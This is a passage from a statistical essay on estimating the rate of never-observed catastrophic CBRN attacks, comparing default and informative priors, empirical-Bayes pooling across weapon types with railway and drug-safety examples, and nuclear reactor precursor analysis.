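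A uniform prior on the Poisson rate gives the same result. The time-invariant rule therefore settles the question of units but not the choice of a, and its implied mean of 0.02 is the highest among the default priors in the table. Sevilla and Erdil attribute this to the virtual success, which artificially makes low rates unlikely. They warn that the rule gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, or when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record. If an analyst starts the record only two years ago, arguing that AI has changed the threat, the rule gives a 33% chance of an attack next year and 83% within ten years, almost entirely because of the virtual success.

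The choice of prior matters less as events accumulate. Sevilla and Erdil compare their 1/λ prior with Laplace's rule for large earthquakes in Chile. Based on only the last three earthquakes, the chance of none in the next seven and a half years is 38% with the 1/λ prior and 24% with Laplace's rule applied to months. Based on the last 14, which go back to 1906, the chance is 44% with the 1/λ prior and 40% with Laplace's rule, this time applied to years.

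*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives the event a 50% chance of happening in the first period. Applied to yearly data starting in 1970, the rule assumes a 50% chance that someone would kill 10,000 people with a contagious agent in 1970, which nobody believes. The essay recommends choosing a lower starting probability based on common sense or the frequency of comparable events.

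Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains how forecasters have used this version to estimate when developers will build artificial general intelligence, another event that has never happened. Each calendar year is a trial, and the forecaster sets the probability for the first one. If that probability is p and the prior contains one virtual success, the probability for the next year after n failures is 1/(1/p + n). Starting from 1/2 gives Laplace's answer of 1.9% after 50 years without the event. Starting from 1 in 100 gives 0.67%, and starting from 1 in 1,000 gives 0.095%. In the last case, the 50 years lower the probability by only about a twentieth.

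### Allowing for a rate of exactly zero

A gamma prior gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero. Jeffreys considered this a defect in the equivalent priors for repeated trials. According to *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010), he thought that his own prior put too much weight near 0 and 1 and that Laplace's uniform prior put too little there. He instead assigned some probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1 and spread the rest evenly between them. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) proposes a slightly different version of this approach.

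*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes a version of the rule in which Jeffreys gave a third of the probability to "never", a third to "always" and spread the last third evenly over everything in between. One year without an attack rules out "always". After 50 such years, the probability of "never" is 98%, and the chance of an attack next year is 1 in 2,704, compared with 1 in 52 if all the probability had been spread evenly from the start. If "never" and "always" start with a quarter each instead, the chance is about 1 in 1,400.

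This is not strong evidence that a catastrophic attack is impossible, because "never" is being compared with an alternative that fits the record poorly. A uniform prior on the yearly probability puts half its weight on values above 50%, which would make 50 quiet years extremely unlikely. Averaged over the whole uniform prior, the chance of an empty record is 1/51, so the record favours "never" by 51 to 1. Against a specific rate of 0.01 per year, which leaves a 50-year record empty 61% of the time, it favours "never" by only 1.6 to 1. For biological attacks, there is also little reason to believe the rate is exactly zero, since at least one group has sought such weapons for mass killing. An analyst who thinks success is almost impossible can use a very low rate instead.

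### The contrast agent

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, is the best-known argument against default priors for events that have not occurred. Its main example comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's article on the rule of three. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. In the first report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had such a reaction. The observed frequency is zero, and the highest plausible risk under the rule of three is 1.8%.

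Winkler and colleagues consider 167 patients with no events and work out the posterior for every symmetric beta prior, Beta(a, a), with a between 0 and 1. The posterior's 95th percentile is 1.8% under the uniform prior (a = 1) and approaches zero as a falls. With only 20 patients, the 95th percentile ranges from near zero to 13.3%, depending on a. If different schools of thought recommend different objective priors, and those priors give very different results, the analysis is not objective.

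The symmetric priors also put half their probability on a risk above 50%, which everyone knows is far too high for a contrast agent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 1/169, or 0.59%, under the uniform prior and 0.30% under the Jeffreys prior. Both are well above the old agent's 0.15%, so a hospital that used either mean would reject the new agent.

Their alternative is an informative prior. Before seeing the data, the analyst estimates the average risk and a value that the risk is very unlikely to exceed, then fits a distribution to both. For the new agent, they take the old agent's 0.15% as the mean and assume a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, five times the mean, which gives a Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95th percentile is 0.11%. They then keep the prior mean at 0.15% and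 vary the prior's weight from the equivalent of one patient to 5,000. The 95th percentile changes substantially but never exceeds 0.4%, less than a quarter of the rule of three's figure.

This is a convincing case against the uniform prior for contrast agents, but the fitted prior puts too much weight on very small risks. Because a is only 0.042, about half of its probability lies on risks below two in a billion. Few radiologists would think a drug had an even chance of being that safe when its predecessor harms one patient in 670. The two judgements used to fit the prior were reasonable, but the fitted curve also implies this belief about very small risks, which nobody had expressed.

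Kerman also found that a mean and a 95% point may not determine a single prior. For a side effect seen in 2 of 1,400 patients, he set the mean at the observed frequency and the 95% point at five times the mean, as Winkler and colleagues had done. Both Beta(0.042, 29.38) and Beta(0.224, 156.4) met these conditions. If 167 new patients then had no reactions, the first would give a posterior mean of 0.021% and the second 0.069%. Two analysts who agreed on the mean and the 95% point could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of three. For priors based on earlier data, Kerman suggests starting with his neutral prior and adding the earlier events and exposure at a reduced weight, since the new situation will differ from the old one.

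### When caution backfires

Smith and his co-authors became interested in the problem after an experimental screening programme tested the blood of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, for rare metabolic disorders. The programme had produced about 13,000 negative results, all correct, and Casey's was the first positive. The family needed to know the probability that she had the disorder, which depended on how often the test gave a false positive, and no false positive had ever been observed.

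The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. No false positives were observed in 13,000 tests. If the false-positive rate were actually zero, Casey would certainly have the disorder. The rule of three gives a maximum rate of 3/13,000, and with that rate, Bayes' rule gives just under a 2% probability that Casey was ill. Using this upper bound made a frightening result look like a probable false alarm, even though statisticians call the bound conservative. After consulting medical experts, Winkler and colleagues chose a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate. This gives a posterior mean of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% probability of illness, about three times the figure from the upper bound.

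A high estimate of the attempt rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose the police discover a plot and want to know how likely it was to succeed, and no such attack has succeeded in the past 50 years. An analyst who cautiously assumes one attempt a year must account for 50 failures. With a uniform prior on the success probability, the posterior mean is 1/52, or 1.9%. An analyst who assumes one attempt every ten years has only five failures to account for and gets 1/7, or 14%. Assuming more attempts therefore makes the discovered plot seem much less likely to have succeeded, even though it looks like the more pessimistic assumption.

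They advise analysts to be candid instead of conservative, which means using all the available information in the prior, reporting the whole posterior, and leaving caution to whoever makes the decision. The appropriate summary of the posterior depends on the question. Casey's parents needed the mean, while a health service deciding whether to adopt the test would need the full distribution to work out how many false positives to expect.

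The article drew two letters, which Browne and Eddings (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, set out alongside the responses. Browne wanted a better simple formula and proposed 3/(n + 1.7) for small samples. The reply was that small samples are where an analyst has the greatest obligation to think about the prior. (Browne had also misstated the exact formula that his own was meant to approximate, and the reply noted that the slip supported his remark that few people know it.)

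Eddings's objection was more serious. He doubted that any probability distribution can represent ignorance, and suggested reporting the likelihood, which is the chance of the observed record at each possible rate. A report could then list every rate whose likelihood is, for example, at least 1/8 of the maximum. After 50 years without an attack, that list includes rates up to 0.042 per year, and lowering the cutoff to 1/32 extends it to 0.069. This method needs no prior, but Eddings agreed that decisions require a realistic one. Winkler and colleagues replied that people usually have to make decisions. They thought researchers should publish the likelihood, commit to a prior, and show how the results change under other reasonable priors.

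### The case for a standard prior

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) also considered zero events, in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*. By Kerman's summary, they criticised priors in which a is below 1, and especially those in which it is close to zero, because the information in such a prior can affect the posterior far too much. They showed by example that it can outweigh a sample much larger than the one the prior supposedly represents. This criticism applies directly to the 0.042 in the contrast-agent prior. Kerman's own example supports their criticism, because the posterior still leaned towards zero after a trial almost 50 times the size of the imaginary sample in his fitted prior.

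The uniform prior avoids this. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen later showed in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) that it is one of only two common default priors that agree with the rule of three, so a Bayesian and a classical statistician would report the same ceiling. Among the symmetric priors with *a* no greater than 1, it also gives the highest 95% point, which is why its supporters call it conservative. Using a standard prior also has the practical advantage of limiting the analyst's discretion. When the record is empty, an analyst who can choose any prior can reach almost any conclusion, and readers may find it hard to tell whether the prior reflects expertise or was chosen for the result it gives.

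The rule of three puts a limit on the expected number of events, and the actual number will vary around that expected number. Tuyl and colleagues also corrected the common misreading that a future period of the same length will probably bring no more than three events. With the uniform prior, 50 years without an attack leave a 6.25% chance of more than three attacks in the next 50 years and a 3.1% chance of more than four, so they suggest a "rule of four" for the actual number.

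There is a good case for using a standard prior to set an upper bound. *Much Ado About Almost Nothing* (Looney and McCracken, 2012) compares eight methods for a case in which dental equipment disrupted an implanted nerve stimulator in none of 70 trials. The 95% upper limits ranged from 3.2% to 5.8%, and the uniform prior gave 4.1%. A difference of that size would change few decisions. The mean is harder to defend. An upper bound that agrees with the rule of three does not make 0.02 attacks per year a sensible central estimate. Kerman attributes the uniform prior's apparent caution to the weight it puts on probabilities around one-half, and that weight is unjustified for a catastrophic attack. A reasonable compromise is to publish the uniform-prior result as a reference point, alongside an informative prior and the reasons for it.

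### How much 50 empty years can settle

Suppose an analyst considers four possible attack rates, each ten times the last, and thinks them equally likely. A record with no attacks changes the probabilities as follows.

| Attack rate per year | Chance of 50 empty years | Probability before | Probability after | Share of the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.5% | 25% | 39% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 95% | 25% | 37% | 12% |
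| 0.01 | 61% | 25% | 24% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 25% | 0.3% | 9% |

The record all but rules out the highest rate, 0.1 a year, favouring 0.001 over it by 141 to 1. But it favours 0.001 over 0.01 by less than 1.6 to 1, and it barely distinguishes 0.0001 from 0.001. It would take 333 years without an attack to favour 0.001 over 0.01 by 20 to 1.

Gamma priors lead to the same conclusion. Suppose two analysts use a = 0.5, one with a prior mean of 0.001 (b = 500) and the other with 0.1 (b = 5). After 50 years without an attempt, the first has a posterior mean of 0.5/550, or 0.0009, and the second 0.5/55, or 0.009. The first estimate has fallen by 9% and the second by 91%, but they are still tenfold apart, down from 100-fold. It would take 490 years in total without an attempt to bring them within a factor of two.

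The record's effect on an estimate also depends on *a*, which measures how firmly the analyst holds the prior. For the same mean, a larger *a* corresponds to a longer imaginary record.

| a | Posterior mean from a prior mean of 0.001 | From 0.01 | From 0.1 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0017 | 0.0020 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.0009 | 0.0050 | 0.0091 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.00095 | 0.0067 | 0.017 | 18 |
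| 5 | 0.00099 | 0.0091 | 0.050 | 51 |

With a = 0.5 and an empty 50-year record, the posterior mean cannot exceed 0.5/50, or 0.01 per year, however high the prior mean. The record therefore limits how high an estimate can be, but it can't correct one that started far too low. If the true rate were 0.01 and an analyst firmly believed it was 0.0001, the most likely outcome of 50 years of observation would be an empty record, which would seem to confirm the belief.

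### Why expected harm calls for the mean

If the harm per success does not depend on the attack rate, expected harm is proportional to that rate. The posterior mean is then the right single number to use, because it gives the same expected harm as averaging over all the possible rates. For an attack that kills a million people, the three default priors give 20,000, 10,000 and 6,700 expected deaths a year.

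With few or no events, the median can be far too low, although many people would find it a more natural best guess than the mean. Kerman's prior gives a median of 0.0019, which would imply 1,900 expected deaths instead of 6,700. In the four-rate example, the median is 0.001 and the mean is 0.003.

The two differ because the high rates contribute so much of the expected harm. In that example, the two lowest rates have 76% of the probability but account for only 13% of the mean. The rate of 0.1 has a probability of only 0.3% after accounting for the record, yet it contributes 9%. Among the default priors, the rates above the 95th percentile contribute 20% of the mean with the uniform prior, 28% with the Jeffreys prior and 34% with Kerman's. An analyst who ignored the top 5% as too unlikely to matter would discard between a fifth and a third of the expected harm.

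A rate's contribution to the mean is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by λ × exp(−λT). For a given prior probability, this product is largest at λ = 1/T, or one attack every 50 years. Much higher rates contribute little because the record has practically ruled them out, and much lower ones because they would cause few attacks. The product stays above half its maximum from about one attack every 200 years to one every 20 (0.005 to 0.05 per year). Two analysts who disagree about the expected harm are therefore mostly disagreeing about how much prior probability belongs in that range. The probability of a 50-year record with no attacks is 78% at the low end of the range and 8% at the high end, so such a record narrows the range a little. Any further narrowing has to come from evidence about something other than the attack itself.

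## Borrowing evidence from attacks with other weapons

The nearest evidence of this kind is the record of attacks with other weapons. Nobody outside a government has ever set off a nuclear weapon, but groups and individuals have used chemical agents many times, and an analyst might expect the chemical record to be of some help in estimating the nuclear rate. The gamma priors so far came from the analyst's judgement or from a convention, but an analyst can instead base one on the records of other weapons.

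### Separate rates, a common rate and partial pooling

Take an invented example in which 50 years of records contain four chemical attacks, one biological attack, and no radiological or nuclear attacks.

An analyst could estimate each rate separately by dividing each weapon's count by 50 years, which gives 0.08, 0.02, 0 and 0 attacks per year. This treats the chemical record as irrelevant to the nuclear rate, and it gives the two unused weapons a rate of zero, which 50 years without an attack cannot establish. The analyst could instead assume that all four weapons share one rate and divide the five attacks by 200 weapon-years (four weapons observed for 50 years each), which gives 0.025 attacks per year for each weapon. But it is hard to believe that a nuclear attack is as likely as a chemical one.

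Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It uses a hierarchical model, which has two levels. Each weapon has its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution that all four weapons share, and attacks with that weapon then follow a Poisson model at that rate. If the shared distribution is Gamma(a, b), the estimate for a weapon with y attacks in T years is (a + y)/(b + T), as before. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026), a paper on demand for airline routes, rewrites this as a weighted average:

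estimate = w × y/T + (1 − w) × a/b, where w = T/(b + T)

The estimate for each weapon is a weighted average of the rate in its own record and the shared mean. A long record gets most of the weight, but if the record is short, the estimate stays close to the shared mean.

The shape parameter *a* determines how much the weapons' true rates differ relative to their mean. The standard deviation of the rates is their mean divided by the square root of *a*, so it is half the mean at *a* = 4, equal to the mean at *a* = 1, and twice the mean at *a* = 0.25. In the example, the shared mean *a*/*b* is 0.025, so *b* = 40*a*. With *a* = 1, *b* is 40 and the nuclear estimate is 1/90, or 0.011 attacks per year. With *a* = 0.25, *b* is 10 and the estimate is 0.25/60, or 0.004 attacks per year.

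| Treatment | Weight on own record | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear, each | Chance of these four counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | 100% | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0 | – |
| Pooling, a = 0.1 | 93% | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.07% |
| Pooling, a = 0.25 | 83% | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.16% |
| Pooling, a = 1 | 56% | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.21% |
| Pooling, a = 4 | 24% | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.14% |
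| Common rate | 0% | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.09% |

The biological estimate hardly changes, because the biological record is already close to the shared mean. The nuclear estimate rises sixfold between weak pooling (a = 0.25) and a common rate, although the nuclear record is the same in both cases. If each nuclear attack killed 100,000 people, expected deaths from nuclear attacks would rise from about 420 a year to 2,500. In every row the four rates add up to 0.1 attacks per year, so pooling only moves expected attacks from one weapon to another.

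### Empirical Bayes on the railways

One way to choose *a* is to estimate it from the counts. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, since data from the whole pool replace the analyst's judgement in the prior. Insurers were doing something similar by the early twentieth century, predicting a customer's claims from a weighted average of the customer's own history and the risk group's average. Drug regulators use a version by the statistician William DuMouchel to find worrying combinations of drug and side effect in very large databases of reports. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) presents it as a good example of how to borrow evidence, partly because the combinations do behave alike.

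*Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes* (Quigley, Bedford and Walls, 2007) offers a closer parallel to rare attacks. It estimates how often passenger trains derail in the United Kingdom. The industry's safety model distinguished 59 ways a derailment could happen. There had been 66 relevant occurrences in six years, but 54% of the types had none, so dividing counts by miles travelled would have given those types a rate of zero.

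They assumed that each type has a constant rate per mile, drawn from a shared gamma distribution, and fitted the distribution to all 59 counts at once. The best fit had a shape parameter of 0.43 and a mean of 7.2 occurrences per ten billion miles. A type's own record received a weight of 72% or 76%, depending on how many miles trains had run under the relevant conditions.

For a type with no occurrences and 257 million miles a year, the fitted values imply 0.05 occurrences a year, or one every 19 years. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.5 a year from the same six years. For a type with six occurrences over the same mileage, the fitted values lower the estimate from one a year to 0.77. The results were close to the safety model's existing estimates, which were based on experience and expert judgement, though the new results were higher for 32 of the 59 types. This agreement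 is reassuring, but it doesn't show how well the results predict later derailments.

Quigley and colleagues then split the pool in two by mileage and fitted each group separately. They concluded that the estimates had changed little, which is true in absolute terms, but the proportional changes were large for the types that had never occurred. In the single pool, such a type had a rate of about 0.05 a year whichever mileage group it belonged to. After the split, the fitted values imply 0.09 in one group and 0.03 in the other. A statistical test on the type whose estimate had changed most found no strong evidence for either grouping. A defensible decision about grouping therefore changed the ratio between the two estimates by almost a factor of three.

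They call defining the pool the greatest practical challenge and warn that it invites abuse. Anyone who wants lower estimates can add extremely rare events that have never occurred, which reduces the shared mean and pulls every other rate down. They suggest that experts assign events to pools on non-statistical grounds before anyone fits a model.

### Why four weapons are too few

The railway analysts had 59 types from which to estimate how much the rates vary. CBRN weapons have only four, and the last column of the table shows that these are too few to estimate that variation precisely. The counts 4, 1, 0 and 0 are most likely when *a* is about 0.7, but they are only 2.5 times as likely there as under a common rate, and three times as likely as when *a* = 0.1. Eddings suggested keeping every rate whose likelihood is at least 1/8 of the maximum. Applying the same rule to *a* would keep every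 pooled row of the table, and the nuclear rate in those rows ranges from 0.002 to 0.025.

An empirical Bayes formula will still produce an answer. One that Quigley and colleagues give needs only simple arithmetic:

a = U²/(W − U²)

U is the total count divided by the total exposure. W is the sum of the squared counts minus the sum of the counts, all divided by the sum of the squared exposures. In the invented example, U is 5/200, or 0.025, and W is (17 − 5)/10,000, or 0.0012. These values give a = 1.09 and a nuclear rate of 0.012.

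If one of the four chemical attacks had been radiological, the counts would be 3, 1, 1 and 0. W would fall to 0.0006, which is less than U², and the formula would give a negative *a*. The usual interpretation is that the counts give no evidence of a real difference between the weapons, which means a common rate and a nuclear estimate of 0.025. If instead the biological attack had been chemical, the counts would be 5, 0, 0 and 0, *a* would be 0.45 and the nuclear estimate would be 0.007. Reclassifying one non-nuclear attack can therefore double the nuclear estimate or cut it by more than 40%.

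This is a general weakness of hierarchical models. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) notes that with very few groups, standard fitting methods sometimes estimate the variation between groups as exactly zero. A Bayesian analyst can avoid this by putting a prior on the variation, but the result then depends heavily on that prior. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) demonstrates this with trials of coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test, at eight schools. Gelman gave every possible standard deviation between schools the same prior weight. With all eight schools, the posterior was sensible, with most of the probability below 20 points on the test's 200-to-800 scale. With only the first three, it had a very long tail of values too high to be credible.

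The estimated variation tends to be too high because a standard deviation has no upper limit but can't be less than zero. This leads to too little pooling, so an empty record would get a rate that is too low. Gelman expects the uniform prior to work well generally, but with fewer than about five groups he recommends a prior that gives little weight to implausibly large differences. His examples use normally distributed data, but he expects the reasoning to apply to other hierarchical models, which include models of counts.

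Suppose two analysts consider only a = 4 (similar weapons) and a = 0.25 (very different weapons). The first gives similar weapons a 90% chance, and the second gives them 10%. The counts 4, 1, 0 and 0 barely change these probabilities, to 89% and 9%. The analysts' nuclear estimates are 0.017 and 0.005, and this threefold difference comes entirely from their priors on the variation between weapons. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) makes the same point about combining medical studies. When there are only a few, analysts can't rely on the data to outweigh the prior.

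In its simplest form, empirical Bayes also understates uncertainty because it treats the fitted distribution as known, as *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* points out. In the example, five attacks in 200 weapon-years are consistent with a common rate anywhere from about 0.010 to 0.053, so the shared mean of 0.025 is a rough estimate. Even with *a* fixed at 1, moving the mean across that range changes the estimated nuclear rate from 0.007 to 0.015. Adding groups reduces this uncertainty only slowly. With 59 types of derailment, the 95% region for the gamma distribution's second parameter still ran from 0.3 billion to 2.5 billion miles, a factor of eight.

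### Whether the weapons are exchangeable

Partial pooling also assumes that the weapons are exchangeable, meaning that before looking at the counts, the analyst has no reason to expect one weapon to have a higher rate than another, so swapping their labels would make no difference. The true rates can still differ under this assumption.

The assumption is plainly false for the four CBRN weapons, which require different materials and skills and appeal to people with different aims. Almost anyone asked to rank the four by frequency before seeing any attack data would put nuclear attacks last. A model that ignores this pulls the nuclear rate up towards a mean based mostly on chemical attacks, and the analyst knows beforehand that the adjustment is probably too large.

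Statistical analysis has also found such differences. Tishler (2013), in *C, B, R, or N*, examined 1,431 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents in 90 countries between 1990 and 2011 and asked what predicted the type of weapon. Holding other factors constant, the odds of a chemical rather than a biological incident were 8.5 times as high if the perpetrator was an identified group that operated internationally, and 3.9 times as high if the motive was religious. These odds were also higher in countries whose chemical exports were large compared with their pharmaceutical exports. Nuclear incidents were much rarer relative to biological ones in countries with a stronger civil service.

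The sample includes hoaxes, which individuals commit more often than groups do, and the model codes lone and unidentified perpetrators as not international. Some of the difference between chemical and biological incidents may therefore be a difference between real attacks and hoaxes. Oddly, the presence of weapons-usable nuclear material in a country predicted chemical incidents over biological ones but did not significantly predict nuclear ones. The overall pattern still counts against treating the four labels as interchangeable.

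How the database sorts incidents also affects pooling. Biological incidents make up 57% of Tishler's sample, but only 10% (28 of 284) of the cases of use or attempted use that Binder counts. START likewise describes chemical incidents as the most common type among more than 200 actual uses. Pooling pulls each rate towards the average of the four, so it would lower the biological rate if hoaxes are included, since that rate is then well above the average, and raise it if they are left out.

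The categories are partly a convention. Tishler's sample has 42 incidents labelled nuclear, none of which was a nuclear attack in the ordinary sense, and some versions of the analysis merge them with the radiological ones. In the invented example, treating radiological and nuclear weapons separately with a = 1 gives them a combined rate of 0.022. Merging them first leaves three categories with a shared mean of 0.033. The combined rate then falls by almost half, to 1/80, or 0.0125, because two empty records are counted as one.

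### Repairing the assumption

Analysts who know why the weapons differ can build that knowledge into the model, normally by adding predictors. The model first adjusts each weapon's expected rate for factors such as the difficulty of obtaining materials, then pools only the variation that the predictors leave unexplained. The weapons need to be exchangeable only after this adjustment, which is a much weaker requirement than being exchangeable without it.

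Four weapons are too few to estimate the effect of even one predictor with any precision, and Gelman notes that models with predictors may need more groups than models without them. Breaking the data down by country gives hundreds of counts instead of four, which makes the estimate of each weapon's rate more accurate. But it does not add any weapons, so an estimate of how much weapons differ is still based on four values.

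Expert judgement can fill the gap. Quigley, Hardman and colleagues (2011) proposed "homogenisation factors" for pools of unlike events in *Merging expert and empirical data for rare event frequency estimation*. Experts judge how frequent each event is relative to the others, and the analyst rescales the records accordingly before pooling them. Suppose an expert in the invented example judges nuclear attacks to be a tenth as frequent as the other three kinds. Fifty nuclear years then count as five years of exposure, and with a = 1 the nuclear rate falls from 0.011 to 0.0028. If the expert says a hundredth, it falls to 0.0003. The estimate follows the expert's factor almost exactly, because an empty record provides almost no evidence to correct it. The method makes the judgement explicit, which is better than hiding it in the choice of a pool, but the estimate is mostly an expert forecast.

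Another reply is to pool only the stages of an attack that the weapons plausibly share. The police may discover plots in similar ways whatever the weapon, through informants or careless talk, even if people start such plots at very different rates. Take another invented case, in which the police stopped eight of 20 chemical plots and neither of two nuclear ones. The separate estimate for nuclear plots is 0%, but two cases are too few to support it. The average over all 22 plots is 36%. Adding ten imaginary plots, stopped at that average rate, to the two real nuclear plots gives an estimate of 3.6/12, or 30%. This is the most defensible use of other weapons' records because it applies them only where they are relevant, but the rate of nuclear attempts still has to be estimated in some other way.

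### Published models of CBRN incidents

Several researchers have fitted statistical models to real CBRN incidents. The best-known count models are by the economists Kate Ivanova and Todd Sandler. According to Tishler's summary, they studied incidents between 1988 and 2004, excluding hoaxes, purely criminal cases, and threats by people who had no agent. Their 2006 study found that democratic, wealthy countries with a strong rule of law experienced more CBRN incidents, and that countries with less corruption experienced fewer. In 2007 they added earlier incidents as a predictor, which had the largest effect on the likelihood of further ones. This fits the clustering into campaigns that Binder describes and is further evidence against the Poisson model's assumption that incidents occur independently at a constant rate.

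Their method, negative binomial regression, is closely related to partial pooling. Counts have a negative binomial distribution when they follow a Poisson model and their rates vary according to a gamma distribution, so this is the same distribution that Quigley, Bedford and Walls fitted to derailments. Here, however, the groups are countries, and the regressions count incidents with all four weapons together, which amounts to complete pooling across weapons. The models can help to explain why one country has more incidents than another, but they cannot give separate rates for chemical and nuclear attacks.

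At the opposite extreme, *Atoms for Terror* (2013) covers only nuclear and radiological incidents, between 1992 and 2006, and uses no evidence from chemical or biological ones. It finds that countries with larger nuclear programmes are more vulnerable, while better security and less corruption reduce the risk. Tishler models all four types side by side, and describes this as a first in the statistical literature. But the model predicts which weapon an incident will involve, given that one occurs, so it estimates each type's share of incidents and not how often incidents occur.

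No published model appears to estimate separate attack rates for the four types with partial pooling between them. The method is well established in insurance, drug safety and engineering, so the lack of such a model probably has more to do with the data than with the method. With only four groups and such obvious differences between them, the estimates would depend mainly on the researcher's choice of prior.

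### When every record is empty

The invented example had five attacks to share out, but for attacks that kill at least 10,000 people, the real counts for non-state actors are 0, 0, 0 and 0. With these counts, the shared mean in empirical Bayes is zero, the formula for *a* becomes zero divided by zero, and every weapon gets a rate of zero. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* mentions this as the one exception to its claim that pooling keeps estimates positive. More flexible methods do not avoid the problem. According to *Poisson Empirical Bayes via Gamma-Smoothed Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2026), when many of the counts are zero, the fitted prior may put positive probability on a rate of exactly zero.

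Complete pooling gives an upper bound, but a deceptively low one. If the four weapons share a single rate, 200 weapon-years without such an attack put the rule-of-three bound at 3/200, or 0.015 per year for each weapon, instead of 0.06 without pooling. Adding six more imaginable weapons that nobody has used would lower it to 0.006. The bound on a contagious biological attack would then be a tenth of its unpooled value, even though nobody had learned anything about biological attacks.

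An analyst can avoid a count of zero by lowering the size threshold until some attacks qualify. Counting every use of a CBRN agent gives more than 200 cases, enough to measure a pooled rate quite precisely. But most of those cases are small chemical attacks, so estimating the rate of attacks that kill 10,000 people requires a separate estimate of what fraction of attacks reach that size.

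## How precursor events are turned into a rate

Attacks with other weapons can substitute for missing cases, and so can precursor events, which are observed events that could have led to an attack but stopped short of one. Engineers in the nuclear industry developed the method for using such events. In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), a valve had stuck open in a similar way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio a year and a half earlier, without causing an accident. The engineers at Three Mile Island never heard about that precursor.

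To turn precursors into a rate, an analyst counts them, estimates each one's escalation probability q (the chance that such an event goes on to become an accident or an attack), adds up these probabilities and divides by the exposure:

rate ≈ (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k)/T

In a hypothetical record of 20 precursors over 50 years, 18 had a 1% chance of escalating and two had a 20% chance. These probabilities sum to 0.58, and dividing by 50 years gives a rate of about 0.012 per year. The two serious events account for more than two-thirds of the rate.

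### The first count of reactor precursors

*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the history of the US programme. In 1978 a committee that had reviewed the first full risk study of American reactors recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse precursors as they occurred. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. For the programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), which covers 1969 to 1979, Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 reports from plant operators, picked 529 for detailed review and identified 169 precursors. In 52 of these, the chance of severe core damage was about 1 in 1,000 or higher.

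Some precursors were events that the safety systems had to deal with, such as a loss of outside power. For these, Minarick and Kukielka estimated the chance that enough of the safety systems would fail. Other precursors were safety systems found broken before they were needed. For these, they also had to estimate how often the plant would have needed the system while it was broken. They assumed that it had been broken for half the interval between tests, so if a monthly test finds a dead backup pump, the pump is assumed to have been dead for half a month. If the plant loses its main water supply three times a year, it can expect 0.125 such losses in half a month. If the remaining systems fail to cope one time in 100, the escalation probability is 0.00125.

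The estimated rate was between 0.0017 and 0.0045 cases of severe core damage per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The escalation probabilities of the 52 most serious events add up to about 1.94. Dividing that sum by the 432 reactor-years of operation gives 0.0045, the top of the range. Three Mile Island contributes 1 to the sum because it ended in core damage. A cable fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 contributes 0.39, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978 contributes 0.25. These three events make up 85% of the total.

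### Objections to the estimate

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an NRC memorandum (Minogue, 1983), explains some of the gap. The institute included reactor-years up to 1982 but no precursors from after 1979, which would lower any rate. It also lowered its estimate to account for repairs that plants had made since the accidents.

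The rest of the disagreement was about escalation probabilities. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) compares the two groups' figures. For the Browns Ferry fire, the institute put the chance of core damage below 0.004, while Minarick and Kukielka put it at 0.39. For Rancho Seco, the figures were less than 0.0004 and 0.25. The two groups drew similar diagrams of how the fire could have developed but assigned different probabilities to the steps. One group assumed that the fire was certain to disable the high-pressure emergency cooling, and the other gave this a 5% chance. Basin and colleagues, who worked for the same company as Minarick and Kukielka, attributed much of the gap to a systematic difference in outlook between the two teams. Experts disagreed by a factor of 100 or more about events at well-documented plants where the equipment could still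 be inspected, so estimates of how close a terrorist plot came to success are unlikely to be more reliable.

The institute also objected to adding a real accident to the probabilities of accidents that had not happened. This is a form of double counting, and a short calculation shows its size. Suppose every precursor has the same escalation probability q. An analyst who scores a precursor as 1 if it ended in an accident, and as q if it did not, gives it an average score of

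q × 1 + (1 − q) × q = 2q − q²

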